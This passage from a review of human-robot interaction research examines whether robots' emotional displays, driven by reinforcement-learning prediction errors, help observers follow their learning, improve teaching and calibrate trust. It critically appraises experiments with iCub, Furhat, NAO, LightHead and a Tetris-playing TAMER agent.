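One difficulty is that a robot can compute prediction errors faster than its face can show them. ClassMate's animations lasted about three seconds each, and a robot that updates its values ten times a second would compute 30 errors in that time. Suppose the two large errors among them are +0.9, when it grips a glass, and −0.8, when the glass slips. If the face shows the largest error, the robot looks joyful, and if it shows the latest large one, the robot looks distressed. The average of the two is 0.05, which would produce no expression under NAO's threshold. A smile for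 the successful grip could also arrive late and still be there when the glass hits the floor. An owner who reasons as the players in the prisoner's dilemma did would then conclude that the robot had wanted to drop it.

NAO could avoid this problem because its task consisted of turns. It showed joy or distress right after it learned whether a colour was correct, then hope or fear before it asked for the next one. Mopping a floor has no natural pauses. A mopping robot could stop to make a face, which takes time, or wait until the end of an attempt, when people can no longer tell which step the expression refers to. The Mastermind robot needs no pause because it hesitates while pointing, which shows its uncertainty during the action it is uncertain about.

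## Whether displays help observers follow the learning

The fourth premise requires that people who see the display understand the learning better than people who don't. Recognizing the emotion isn't enough, because a person may see a robot's hand waver over a ball, correctly take this for doubt, and still not know whether the robot will find the right ball next time. A test of this premise needs a comparison group that sees no display, and questions about the learning that have right and wrong answers. Each of the two main experiments with observers of prediction-error displays falls short on one of these requirements.

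### What counts as following the learning

Someone who follows a robot's learning should be able to predict its next action, judge how much it has learned, tell an exploratory move from a mistake, and notice when it has finished learning. Researchers can check each of these judgments against the robot's log. The puzzle experiment by Richter, Wersing and Vollmer showed that people's own opinion of how well they understand is a poor substitute for these checks.

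Predicting the next action seems the easiest of these to test, but a display can make the results misleading. Suppose an ε-greedy robot chooses among five balls and explores 20% of the time, picking any of the five at random. It takes the ball with the highest learned value in 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 84% of its turns, so an observer who knew all the learned values could predict 84% of its choices. Blind guessing would be right 20% of the time. If the robot looks at its chosen ball before pointing, an observer can be right every time without knowing any of the values. Seeing where the arm will go is useful to someone standing in its way, but the observer has learned nothing about the robot's learned values. To measure what observers know about those values, researchers would have to switch the display off and ask them to predict what the robot will do in its next attempt.

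In a study by Hilpert and colleagues, people who watched robots without any display already estimated the robots' progress well, so a display could improve those estimates only a little. It could do more to help people judge how fast a robot is improving.

The owner of the robot in the bedroom could not tell exploration from error. A fair test of whether observers can do so has to include both exploratory wrong moves and wrong moves that were the robot's best guess. With ten of each, an observer who calls all twenty exploration will recognise every exploratory move but be right only half the time. Neither of the two main experiments included such a test.

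Researchers often measure how people feel about the robot rather than whether they understand its learning. *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions* examined how 167 people perceived a robot. They watched it practise a physical task with different gaze patterns and arm speeds, imagining that they had taught it the task. Such perceptions matter to a manufacturer, but they can improve without people understanding the robot's learning any better.

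Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban (2026), in *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots*, showed 100 people ten short clips of Reachy Mini, a simple robot that doesn't look human. Participants were only moderately good at naming the emotions, and pleasure was among those they recognised less reliably. They still found the robot warmer and more sociable when its expression was positive. This could mislead people who watch a learning robot, because one that starts with low estimates shows much of its joy early and so could seem warmest when it is least competent.

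Satisfaction is just as unreliable a guide to whether an explanation helps. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), people practised chess puzzles with a computer assistant that recommended moves. One group received no explanations. A second read empty ones, for example that the recommended move was the best, which they already knew. A third read useful ones, for example that the move attacked the king and a rook at once. People found the empty explanations about as satisfying as the useful ones, but the useful ones helped them more in a later test.

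### The iCub and the five balls

In *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, Matarese and Sciutti (2020) built a display based on the TDRL theory and tested it with 23 people. Each participant sat across a table from iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, with five balls in a row between them. The robot had to learn a sequence of balls that the investigator had fixed in advance. Participants used a joystick to rate its choices from −100 to +100, and the robot learned from these ratings.

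Everyone took part in two sessions. In the mechanical session, the robot only pointed at the balls. In the expressive session, it looked at the chosen ball before pointing. If it was uncertain, it first moved its hand in mid-air as though thinking. Its facial expression after each result depended on whether the prediction error was positive, negative or neutral.

After the expressive session, participants rated the robot as more able to feel pleasure (p = 0.002) and joy (p = 0.0001), and as more human-like (p = 0.0001), more alive (p < 0.0001) and more likeable (p = 0.037). Matarese and Sciutti conclude that an emotional response is enough to make a robot transparent to its teacher. These ratings can't support that conclusion, because a robot that smiles will seem more capable of joy than one that never changes its expression, even if it smiles at random.

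The joystick data provide better evidence. In the mechanical session, participants on average began to respond when the robot was halfway through pointing, but in the expressive session they began while it was still looking at the ball. They had evidently understood which ball it was about to choose and could judge the choice before its arm moved.

Matarese and Sciutti stress, though, that people had understood only the robot's gaze. The robot would have looked at the ball the same way if it had chosen at random, so early feedback shows that people could foresee the action, but not that they knew why the robot chose that ball. Because the robot looked before it pointed, people also had more time to respond.

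Hesitation worked less well. People gave negative feedback while the robot's hand was wandering, strongly if the robot then chose a wrong ball but slightly even if it then chose the right one. Matarese and Sciutti suggest that people noticed the robot needed help and wanted to communicate something to it. They may also have taken the wandering hand for the start of a wrong choice. *Toward Robots' Behavioral Transparency of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (Matarese, Sciutti and colleagues, 2021) reports that movements meant to show uncertainty did sometimes lead people to misread the robot's action.

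This is a serious problem for a robot that learns from its audience. If its program counts every joystick movement as reward, a robot that shows doubt by hesitating over the right ball receives a small punishment, which lowers the value of a correct choice. The 2021 article offers a partial remedy because it identifies a period when the teacher's feedback is reliable enough to use as reward. A robot could ignore joystick movements outside that period.

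The 2021 article also concludes that teachers understood the learning process better when the robot was expressive, and that they preferred the expressive version to the mechanical one. Movements revealed the robot's internal state better than facial expressions did. This is awkward for Broekens and Chetouani, who rely mainly on the face. A face that shows whether an error was positive or negative, the part of the display closest to their proposal, was less informative than a glance or a wavering hand.

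Even the general finding of better understanding doesn't show that emotion helped, because the expressive session added gaze, hesitation and facial expressions together. The gaze alone could have produced the whole benefit. Testing every combination of the three would take eight sessions, but adding one in which the robot looked before pointing but didn't hesitate or change its face would help a good deal. If observers understood that robot as well as the fully expressive one, the hesitation and facial expressions would have added nothing.

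### Faces, speech and a stop button

Angelopoulos and colleagues used a more direct measure in their experiment with the Furhat, the robot head that learned to move two cubes between three pillars. They asked 108 people to press a stop button when they believed the robot had learned the best path to the arrangement they had chosen as the goal. Participants watched by video link and could follow each move on a screen, which also showed the goal.

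A third of the participants heard the robot comment on its moves with phrases such as "I am doing great". Another third saw facial expressions, and the rest saw expressions for most small errors and heard comments for larger ones. All three versions depended on the prediction error.

People who heard comments pressed the button earlier than people who saw faces (p = 0.046), which the researchers take as evidence that speech made the robot more transparent. But pressing earlier is an improvement only if the others pressed too late. If the robot masters the path on its fourth run, a person who stops it after the third is as wrong as one who stops it after the fifth. Accuracy depends on the gap between when a person pressed and when learning ended, and the researchers found no significant difference in that gap between the groups.

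They also write that participants pressed the button as soon as the robot had learned the best path. If everyone did this, the faces worked as well as the speech, but if only those who heard speech did, the gap should have been smaller in that group.

The gap is also hard to interpret. Angelopoulos and colleagues report an average difference but do not specify whether early and late presses could cancel out. If half of a group pressed two runs too early and the other half two runs too late, the average would be zero, although nobody had judged correctly. The researchers also compared the presses with when the robot's values converged, but they had asked participants about the path, which a robot can master earlier. In that case, a participant who pressed exactly when the robot mastered the path would have counted as pressing too early.

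Speech may have led people to stop sooner simply because it was encouraging. Someone who hears a robot say it is doing great may believe it without checking the moves. The comments also did not indicate when learning had ended. At an error of zero, which a robot shows once it has nothing left to learn, one of the two possible comments was that it was learning in baby steps.

The experiment's most important omission is a group that saw the moves without any comments or expressions. With only two cubes and three pillars, the best path takes few moves, and people could see on the screen whether the robot was still making detours. They might have judged just as well from the moves alone. The experiment therefore can't show whether speech or faces helped, or whether both distracted people from the cubes.

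Faces did affect what people thought of the robot. Those who got a mixture of faces and speech found it warmer (p = 0.027) and more capable of feelings (p = 0.043) than those who only heard speech. Those who saw only faces found it more awkward than those who heard only speech (p = 0.037). Ratings of safety, comfort and reliability did not differ. People stopped the robot at different times depending on whether it expressed its errors in words or on its face, but Angelopoulos and colleagues did not show that either group understood the learning better.

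### Showing the learning without emotion

Words may work better than a face, and showing what the robot has learned might work better still. Hirschmanner and Vincze (2022), in *Robot Learning from Humans in Everyday Life Scenarios*, describe an experiment they published with colleagues in 2021. The humanoid robot Pepper learned words for objects and actions by tracking which words people used while handling which objects. In one version, a tablet on the robot displayed its current vocabulary and what its speech recognition had heard. In another, the robot looked and pointed at objects to ask for a word or to announce one it had learned. A third version had neither feature.

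The 32 participants did not perform significantly better with either addition. Those who knew more about the state of the system felt more in control and thought that the robot had learned more, but this doesn't show that the knowledge caused either effect. People who are good at teaching robots may also be better at keeping track of them. The pointing made people interact more, but it also made the training data noisier. A list of learned words contains much more information than a smile, and it didn't significantly improve people's performance, which is a reason to doubt that a smile would.

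Sounds did better on a simpler question, whether people could tell what state a robot was in. In *Learning to Communicate Functional States with Nonverbal Expressions for Improved Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), a robot used reinforcement learning to find sounds for three states: accomplished, progressing and stuck. It adjusted the sounds using people's feedback, and afterwards those people were significantly better at classifying its state. Pitch bend mattered more than the other properties of the sound. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the same people had helped shape the sounds.

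These three states would be useful to someone watching a robot learn. The sounds for "accomplished" and "stuck" would distinguish mastery from steady failure, which joy and distress can't do. But to choose the right sound, the robot must detect whether it has reached its goal, which it can't do from the prediction error alone.

A robot can also use gaze to show what it has learned. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a robot that learns preferences from demonstrations and, while the person is teaching, indicates its current guess at the correct next action. They tested this with a virtual character and then with PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels that gave the feedback through its gaze. The feedback could improve both the teaching and people's understanding of what the robot could do.

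This kind of gaze might solve the problem at the junction, where the robot turns left although its charging station is on the right. If it looks right while turning left, its values favour the right turn and it is exploring. If it looks left, it has learned the wrong thing. Observers could then tell these two cases apart, which they can't do from expressions of joy and distress. But they would first have to learn what the gaze means, because people normally expect a robot to go where it is looking, and the participants in the iCub experiment relied on this expectation.

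A screen avoids such confusion but looks less natural. *Situated Language Understanding with Human-like and Visualization-Based Transparency* compared human-like cues with pictures of internal processes in a robot that interprets spoken commands and pointing. The experiment had 20 participants, and its measures included the accuracy of their mental models. The paper argues for visualisation, although most research on making robots transparent uses human-like behaviour.

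A robot can also choose behaviour that reveals what it knows. In their review, Habibian and colleagues describe a robot arm that helps to assemble a chair and asks its teacher to choose between two movements. If both movements grasp the chair leg in the same way but carry it to different places, the teacher can see that the robot knows how to pick up the leg but not where to put it. An expression of doubt would show only that the robot was uncertain about something. The reviewers report that robots designed to communicate their learning can improve teaching and increase trust. They also say that measuring people's practical understanding while the robot is learning remains an unsolved problem, so research on other ways of communicating learning lacks good tests too.

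One of the better tests used written explanations. In *Transparent Interaction Based Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Bagheri, De Winter and Vanderborght, 2022), 67 people watched videos of a robot arm assembling nine parts. The robot had learned the order of assembly by reinforcement learning, but it got stuck because the researchers had withheld some of the rules. Participants could ask why it had picked a part. They then chose which of three instructions to teach it, and only one was correct.

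In the informative version, the robot listed the parts already in place and those it considered possible next. In the other version, it answered only "I am programmed to select this object". The informative list could reveal a mistake. For example, if the robot had not learned that the square pegs go in before the separator, it could list the separator as possible while the pegs were still on the table. People who received the informative explanations were twice as likely to complete the task without teaching a wrong instruction.

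Both versions answered the question, but only one answer contained useful information. The experiment therefore shows that the content of the explanations helped, not just getting a reply. Experiments on emotional displays need the same kind of comparison.

### Replaying the display from another run

Researchers can make an uninformative display, the equivalent of an empty sentence, by recording a robot's expressions in one learning run and playing them back in another. They would show the same learning run to three groups. One group would see the robot without a display, another with its live display, and the third with the recorded one. The recorded smiles and frowns would look natural but would not correspond to what the robot is learning.

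If the group with the live display does best on questions about the learning, people are using the information in the expressions. If people answer equally well with either expressive robot, and better than with the plain one, the expressions must help in some other way, perhaps by holding people's attention. If both expressive robots are more likeable than the plain one but people's answers are no better, the displays don't help people follow the learning.

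An early experiment came close to this design. In *iCat*, Leite, Martinho and colleagues (2008) used a robot with a movable cat's face as a chess opponent. After the person's move, the robot's program compared its evaluation of the position with the one it had predicted, and selected one of nine reactions. The difference between the two evaluations resembles a prediction error, although the robot was not learning to play. The robot also had a longer-lasting mood that depended on how good its position was.

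Nine people aged 7 to 31 played three chess problems, each with a different version of the robot. One version expressed the computed emotions, one expressed random emotions and one expressed none. During the games, participants had to use their own analysis to judge whether the robot was winning, losing or neither. The researchers compared these answers with a chess program's evaluation. The correlation, which would be 1 if both put the positions in the same order, was 0.93 with the computed emotions, 0.68 with none and 0.49 with random ones.

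People followed the game better when the expressions matched it, and mismatched expressions seem to have been worse than a blank face. This second result is a reason to include a group without a display in any such experiment. If researchers compared only live and recorded displays and found a difference, they couldn't tell whether the live display helped or the recorded one did harm.

The experiment was too small to be conclusive. A correlation of 0.49 would not be significant with nine answers, yet the paper gives p = 0.01, so the analysis must have counted several answers from each person as if they were independent. The random version was also more misleading than truly random reactions would have been, because its program excluded the one correct reaction each time. The robot's mood revealed who was ahead, whereas a prediction error shows only that the position has become better or worse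 than expected. People who just repeated the robot's mood would have scored well. A display limited to joy and distress at prediction errors might not have helped them as much.

For a learning robot, researchers would have to choose the recording carefully, because joy tends to fade in every run as the values settle. A recording from the same stage of another run would therefore have the wrong expression for many individual moves but still show roughly how far the learning had progressed. It would be a good control when observers are asked whether a particular move was a mistake, but not when they are asked about progress. For questions about progress, researchers should play expressions from early in learning over moves from late in learning, and vice versa.

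Research on written explanations already uses placebos. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested explanations of a program's forecasts of a household's electricity consumption, with a placebo control to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having more text. Across 2,730 judgements on five tasks, the explanations never improved accuracy, but they raised confidence. The control showed that this rise came from the presence of text, not its content. The judges were language models standing in for lay readers, so the result doesn't predict how people will respond to a robot's face. But studies of robots' displays could easily use the same method and record confidence together with accuracy. Recording both matters because a display that makes owners surer of a wrong judgement is worse than one they ignore.

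The Furhat experiment would have needed only two more groups of this kind, each with 36 people. One would have watched a silent robot with a neutral face, and the other expressions recorded in a different run. Angelopoulos and colleagues could then have compared how far each group's presses were from the run in which the robot first mastered the path.

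## Whether displays improve teaching

A teacher's response to a display changes what the robot learns next. Suppose a robot hesitates in front of two drawers and then opens the wrong one. Its teacher might point to the right drawer because the hesitation showed that the robot was unsure. They might stay for another ten attempts because the hesitation motivated them. Or they might praise the robot for trying, so that the display changes the reward the robot receives. Pointing will probably help the robot, and extra attempts may help too, but undeserved praise can teach it to open the wrong drawer. An experiment on teaching therefore has to measure what the robot learned as well as what the teacher did.

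### Teaching three colours

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens tested whether emotional displays based on the TDRL theory help people teach. They had 61 adults each teach one of three versions of NAO, the small humanoid robot, to turn its eyes red, green or blue on request. Twenty people taught a version that expressed no emotion and made neutral remarks such as "Check". Another 20 taught one that expressed joy, distress, hope and fear. The other 21 taught one that also named the colour it was hoping for or afraid of. In each round, the robot asked for a colour, the participant named one, the robot lit up its eyes, and the participant told it whether the colour was right.

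The three versions learned about equally fast. The researchers also recorded how often people asked for a colour the robot had not yet learned, how often they repeated a known colour while others were still missing, and whether they switched colours after a success or a failure. None of these measures differed significantly between the groups (smallest p = 0.385). In the questionnaires, the only difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons was that people found the robot with emotions more novel than the neutral one (3.69 against 3.24 on a scale from 1 to 5, p = 0.034).

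Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens conclude that in simple tasks such emotions neither help nor hurt. This conclusion is a little too strong. With 20 people per group, a comparison of two groups has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is large, about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

A bigger limitation is that the robot didn't learn from what people told it. In the master's thesis behind the experiment, *Is human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning enhanced if the robot emotes its learning progress?*, Lycklama à Nijeholt (2023) explains that she programmed the correct reward in advance so that speech recognition errors wouldn't affect the learning. Participants could influence the learning only through the order in which they asked for the colours.

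That order hardly matters. For red, green and blue alike, a robot that never repeats a wrong answer needs two tries on average to find the right colour, and one that always guesses at random needs three. A teacher therefore can't speed up the learning by starting with a particular colour. They can only slow it down, by asking again for a colour the robot already knows. Participants could avoid this by remembering which colours they had seen in the robot's eyes, so even a perfectly informative face could hardly have improved their teaching.

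The thesis also reports that, in the debriefing, everyone who had taught a robot with emotions could identify all the emotions it had expressed. One participant thought the robot had trouble learning the colours it feared, which was close to the intended meaning, since the fear signal predicted a wrong choice. Another thought it feared colours with negative associations, because the only colour it had shown fear of happened to be red.

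### Do the three conditions explain the result?

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens decided afterwards that their task had been unsuitable. They propose three conditions for future experiments:

- The task should be too complex for the teacher to oversee easily.
- The robot should have enough autonomy for the teacher to have a reason to step in.
- The emotion should tell the teacher how to influence what the robot does.

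The conditions about complexity and autonomy explain the result. Teachers could see which colours the robot knew, and it never did anything they might have wanted to stop. The owner of the robot in the bedroom, however, can't see what it has learned, and that robot moves about on its own. We therefore learn little from the colour experiment about whether a display would help that owner.

The condition about the emotion's message requires the display to show what the teacher should do, and making the task harder would not meet it. A robot that shows distress at an empty drawer might need someone to point to the right drawer, or it might only need more time to search, but its expression is the same in both cases. Broekens and Chetouani proposed these emotions for a different purpose, which was to show how the learning is going.

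The researchers' examples suggest how a display might meet this demand. If a robot looks hopeful because it wrongly predicts a benefit, the teacher can stop it, and if it looks afraid of a real danger, the teacher can steer it elsewhere. An owner who sees a robot roll hopefully towards a cupboard can correct it only if they know that the robot is hopeful about the cupboard and that the cupboard is empty. An emotional display would probably help a teacher most in such cases of false hope, since it would reveal a wrong prediction before the robot acted on it.

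Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens suggest counting constructive interventions in such a task. Researchers would have to check that the interventions were constructive, because a teacher who stops a robot at every sign of fear may prevent it from learning its way around.

Researchers could misuse these conditions to dismiss every negative result. To prevent this, they could test the same display in an easy task and a hard one, and state in advance that it should help only in the hard one. If it helped in neither, the proposal would have failed. The thesis made one prediction before the experiment, that teachers might avoid a colour the robot feared and so leave it unlearned, but nothing in the data suggests that they did.

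### Signals that tell the teacher what to do

In an experiment that resembles the colour task, a robot learned more when it asked for particular examples. In *Why Robots Should Be Social* (de Greeff and Belpaeme, 2015), people taught animal categories to LightHead, a robot with a childlike projected face. In each of 50 rounds, the teacher secretly chose one of three animal pictures and gave its category, such as "mammal". The robot guessed which picture the teacher meant and found out whether it was right. Of the 38 people in the analysis, half taught a robot that first looked at the picture least like anything it knew and made a remark such as "I would like to learn this one".

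With these requests, the robot guessed correctly in 62.6% of rounds, compared with 56.6% without them (p = 0.033). Teachers chose the requested picture 56.3% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Unfamiliar animals are probably harder to guess, so the difference in correct guesses may understate how much more the robot learned.

Both versions of LightHead expressed joy after a correct guess and sadness after a wrong one, so these emotions can't explain the difference. The robot also had no more autonomy than NAO, since the teacher chose the topic of every round. But it made a request that teachers could follow and that affected its learning.

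There are two reasons to be cautious about this benefit. Teachers who followed the requests more often did not clearly get better results. The correlation was 0.09, but with only 19 people this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable link. The benefit also appeared mainly among women, and de Greeff and Belpaeme had not designed the experiment to explain this difference.

#### Looking before acting

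The idea that a learner should help its teacher in this way is older than the TDRL theory. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) drew on research into child development to propose gesture, gaze and hesitation as signals from learner to teacher. People trained their simulated robot, Sophie, in a virtual kitchen by setting a reward on a coloured bar.

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) found that people used rewards to guide future actions as well as to comment on past ones. The guiding rewards cause a problem for ordinary reinforcement learning. If a teacher tries to get Sophie, the learning agent, to pick up a nearby bowl by giving her a reward, the algorithm credits whatever she did just before. When Thomaz and Breazeal gave people a separate way to guide the next action, learning improved significantly on several measures.

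Once teachers can guide the next action, it helps them to know what the learner is considering. Huang and colleagues report that people gave Thomaz and Breazeal's agents more informative rewards when the agents used gaze to show what they were about to do, and that this sped up learning. Thomaz (2006), in a thesis also called *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, likewise concluded that a more transparent learner gets different instruction and learns better from it. This gaze expresses no emotion, but it meets the condition about the emotion's message because it shows an action before it happens and the teacher has a way to change that action.

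A clear display can still be useless if the teacher has no way to act on it. The teachers of NAO and the Mastermind robot could choose a colour or rate a finished guess, but they couldn't tell the robot to try something else.

#### Showing a wrong prediction

Huang and colleagues tested in more detail when it helps to show a learner's prediction. Their learner watched demonstrations and assigned a probability to each of 1,024 possible sorting rules. When the teacher picked up an object, the learner used the probabilities of all the rules to work out the most likely bin, then indicated it. The learner moved faster when it was more certain, so if it gave a bin a probability of 0.7, it moved at 70% of its top speed.

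In the online experiment, 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects in two rings around three bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in the outer ring in the bin with the same shape. The benefit of the displays depended on the learner's initial beliefs.

| Learner at the start | Effect of showing its predictions |
|---|---|
| Strongly prefers the nearest bin | teachers demonstrate more outer-ring objects, and the learner performs better |
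| No preference | the learner performs no better, but teachers judge it more accurately |
| Cannot take shape into account | teachers give more examples and judge it more accurately, but it performs worse |

The learner that preferred the nearest bin had a misconception that its teacher could discover and correct. Everyone taught without the display first, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. But practice should also have helped people who taught the learner that had no preference, and that learner's performance did not improve.

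The learner that ignored shape could not learn the rule for the outer ring, but its teachers kept giving it examples of that rule until they realised this. A robot that looks distressed whenever it fails could waste teachers' effort in the same way, because its expression can't show whether it needs more examples or is unable to learn the task.

Huang and colleagues then had 17 students teach the robot PR2, which preferred the nearest bin and showed its predictions by turning its head. They did not explain the gaze. Nine students understood that it had to do with the robot's belief about the sorting rule. The others thought the robot was nodding or watching where the object came from. The gaze display improved the robot's performance only when its teacher was one of the nine who understood it. Almost nobody noticed that the robot's head turned faster when it was more certain, and in the online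 experiment learners that always moved at the same speed did just as well. Teachers evidently benefited from seeing the robot's prediction but not its certainty.

An emotional display could have conveyed part of this. A learner that frowned whenever a demonstration contradicted its prediction would have frowned mostly at outer-ring objects, and an attentive teacher would have known which examples to give. But the teacher would have had to notice the pattern over several objects, whereas the learner that moved towards the wrong bin showed at once what it had misunderstood.

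### More effort from the teacher

Teachers can also give a robot more and better examples because they care how well it does. In *Robots that express emotion elicit better human teaching*, Leyzberg, Avrunin and colleagues (2011) asked people to demonstrate several dances to a robot, which appeared to imitate them. After each demonstration, the robot received a score for accuracy, and the participant decided whether to demonstrate that dance again. One group heard the robot respond to its scores with appropriate emotion, a second heard emotional responses that often didn't fit the scores, and a third heard apathetic responses.

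People whose robot responded appropriately demonstrated the dances significantly more often and more accurately than people whose robot was apathetic or expressed ill-fitting emotions. Including the group with ill-fitting emotions showed that emotional speech had to suit the scores to have this effect, which a comparison with an apathetic robot alone could not have shown.

But the robot wasn't learning. Leyzberg and colleagues had fixed its dancing and scores in advance, so both were the same for everyone, however well people demonstrated. This strengthens the experiment, because the robot's progress could not influence how people taught. The result shows that a display can improve teaching with no learning process behind it. A manufacturer who only wanted more demonstrations could link a few phrases to a score, without using prediction errors.

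Prediction errors might be a poor basis for displays meant to encourage a teacher to try again, because a robot that expresses them stops showing distress if it keeps getting the same low score. A robot that responds to the score itself would keep showing disappointment, and so might keep encouraging its teacher. Leyzberg and colleagues' robot had no values to update, so their experiment can't show whether people would also work harder for a robot whose emotions fade in this way.

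#### Two graphs above a Tetris board

More effort from the teacher doesn't always produce a better learner. In the 2013 paper *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues had 51 people train a program to play Tetris over up to seven days. The program used TAMER, a method that learns to predict how a person will rate each action and picks the action with the highest predicted rating. People pressed one key for good moves and another for bad ones.

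Li and colleagues showed some trainers a bar graph of the lines the program had cleared in each game. Others saw a graph of how uncertain the program was about each move, and a control group saw no graph. The trained programs then played without their trainers.

| Group | Training time compared with control | Feedback compared with control | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
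| No graph | – | – | 926.5 |
| Performance graph | 220% more | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty graph | 128% more | 390% more | 645.1 |

Both graphs made people train for longer and give more feedback, but the group that gave by far the most feedback trained the programs that cleared the fewest lines. Li and colleagues present one graph's result as an improvement in lines cleared and the other's as a decline, but neither differed significantly from the control group's (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24). Nearly five times as much feedback therefore brought no detectable benefit.

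The way the program computed its uncertainty suggests why. It compared the current position of the Tetris board with the three most similar positions for which it had already received feedback:

U = 0.55 · d₁ + 0.3 · d₂ + 0.15 · d₃

Here d₁ is the distance to the most similar of these positions, and d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the next two. If the distances are 2, 3 and 4, the uncertainty is 2.6. As soon as the trainer presses a key, the current position counts as one with feedback, so the distances become 0, 2 and 3 and the uncertainty falls to 1.05. It falls by the same amount whether the trainer judged the move correctly, misjudged it or hit the wrong key.

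Trainers who wanted to shrink the bar could therefore do so without teaching the program anything useful. Li and colleagues found that people shown the uncertainty graph spread their feedback over a wider range of positions, including many that probably didn't help the program learn. They use the saying "you get what you measure", from management research, to describe this pattern.

This experiment met all three conditions from the colour study: Tetris has more than 2²⁰⁰ possible board positions, the program chose its own moves, and the uncertainty graph pointed to the moves that most needed feedback. The programs still did not play better, so meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee success. The graph did not express emotion, so the experiment does not test the TDRL theory.

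Knox and Stone (2012) tried to get a trainer's attention by having an agent choose actions it rated as worse when the trainer gave feedback less often. Li and colleagues report that this agent received more feedback than one that always chose the action it rated best, but performed worse.

An expression of joy could become a score of this kind too. If a teacher rates the same correct action 3 every time, the robot soon stops smiling. If the teacher alternates between 3 and 1 and the robot's learning rate is 0.5, the robot's value for the action ends up swinging between about 1.67 and 2.33. Each rating of 3 then produces an error of about 1.33, so the robot shows joy every second time for as long as the teacher continues. A teacher who tries to make the robot smile would therefore learn to rate inconsistently.

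### Kinder ratings

In the experiment with the Mastermind robot, the display may have influenced the rewards themselves. Angelopoulos and colleagues had two groups of 14 people rate the robot's guesses at a secret code. Both versions of the robot responded to the ratings with joy or sadness, but only one also expressed its certainty while it pointed at the balls. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding the certainty display, not the effect of emotion in general.

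The added display did not significantly improve people's answers about the robot's learning. About three quarters of those who saw it believed that the robot had learned from their ratings, compared with half of the others (p = 0.18). After giving a rating, 78% of those who saw the display thought the robot now understood what to do next, compared with 64% of the others (p = 0.65). Those who saw it also rated the robot somewhat higher on meeting their expectations, with an average of 3.9 compared with 3.3 on a five-point scale (p = 0.07). The questions asked what people believed about the robot, and the researchers did not check whether those beliefs were right, so even significant differences would not have shown better understanding.

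The ratings differed more clearly, averaging 0.93 for the robot with the added display and 0.09 for the other robot on a scale from −3 to 3 (p = 0.07). Angelopoulos and colleagues had predicted that people would empathise more with the robot that expressed its certainty and would reward it more. They count this result as confirmation, although its p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05. They inferred the greater empathy from the ratings, because they measured empathy only before the game, with a questionnaire about people's general disposition. It is unclear from the ratings alone whether people were being kind or the robot happened to make better guesses.

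If the display makes people kinder, it could harm the robot's learning in several ways. The mildest case is a teacher who adds the same bonus to every rating. Suppose the robot keeps one value for each possible code, all values start at zero and the learning rate is 0.5. A wrong guess that deserves −1 ends up with a value of −0.5, so the robot prefers a code it hasn't tried yet. If a kind teacher rates the guess 1, its value rises to 0.5, and the robot makes the same wrong guess again. The bonus delays the search until the robot has tried every code often enough that the bonus raises all the values equally and no longer matters.

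A bonus does more damage in a task without a fixed length. Suppose each step of a delivery deserves −0.1, and completing it earns 3 and ends the task. If the teacher adds a bonus of 0.84, the difference between the two average ratings in the Mastermind experiment, each step earns 0.74. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that wanders forever collects a discounted total of 0.74 / (1 − 0.9) = 7.4, much more than it would get for completing the delivery. Out of sympathy, the teacher has created a positive reward cycle like those that people set up for the virtual dog.

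Teachers' kindness does the most harm when it is selective. Suppose a teacher rates a confident correct guess 2, but adds 1.5 to a poor guess worth 1 because the robot looked unsure. The poor guess now earns 2.5, so the robot learns to prefer it. Once the robot has made this guess often enough to look confident, the teacher may stop adding the extra 1.5, and the same guess gets a lower rating. An expression of uncertainty can also lower the rewards, since people gave iCub negative feedback while its hand was wandering, even before correct choices. Designers therefore can't assume they know in advance whether a display will raise or lower the rewards.

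People's ratings also changed over time. Angelopoulos and colleagues noticed a change of strategy in 43% of the people who saw the certainty display and in 14% of the others (p = 0.1), and suggest that greater transparency was the reason. One participant's ratings averaged 2.4 in the first five trials and −0.8 afterwards, and the participant explained that positive reinforcement works between people "but not with robots". People may well change strategy because they understand a learner better, but they may also do so because it confuses them. This participant's explanation was wrong, since Q-learning does respond to positive rewards. But it can't detect that a teacher has become stricter, so the lower ratings would affect it as if its guesses had become worse.

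Teachers respond emotionally even when a robot has no emotional display. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues (2008) listened to people who taught a robot dinosaur which toy buildings to knock down. Unprompted, people spoke to it with intense emotion. They often spoke before the robot had finished an action, and what they said depended on how well it had done so far. Kim and colleagues point out that this dependence contradicts the common assumption in reinforcement learning that the reward for an action does not depend on what came before. A display that makes teachers more emotional could make this problem worse.

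Subtracting the teacher's average rating from each new one can remove some of the distortion, because it cancels any bonus the teacher adds to every rating. It doesn't cancel a bonus the teacher gives only when the robot looks unsure, so the robot also needs a way to tell reassurance from evaluation. Kim and colleagues distinguish directions before an action, guidance while the robot is indicating what it intends to do, and feedback afterwards. A robot could treat only the feedback as reward and still accept encouragement at other times. If it can detect for itself whether the drink has arrived, it could leave praise out of the reward and use the teacher's help only to choose what to try next.

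## Whether displays bring trust into line with competence

A teacher eventually has to decide whether to leave the robot to work alone. Suppose the teacher has ten glasses to put away and lets the robot carry nine. If the robot delivers 90% of glasses safely, the teacher's trust is well calibrated. If it delivers only 50% safely, the teacher trusts it far too much and can expect four or five broken glasses. In that case, a display that persuaded the teacher to hand over the tenth glass would increase trust and make calibration worse.

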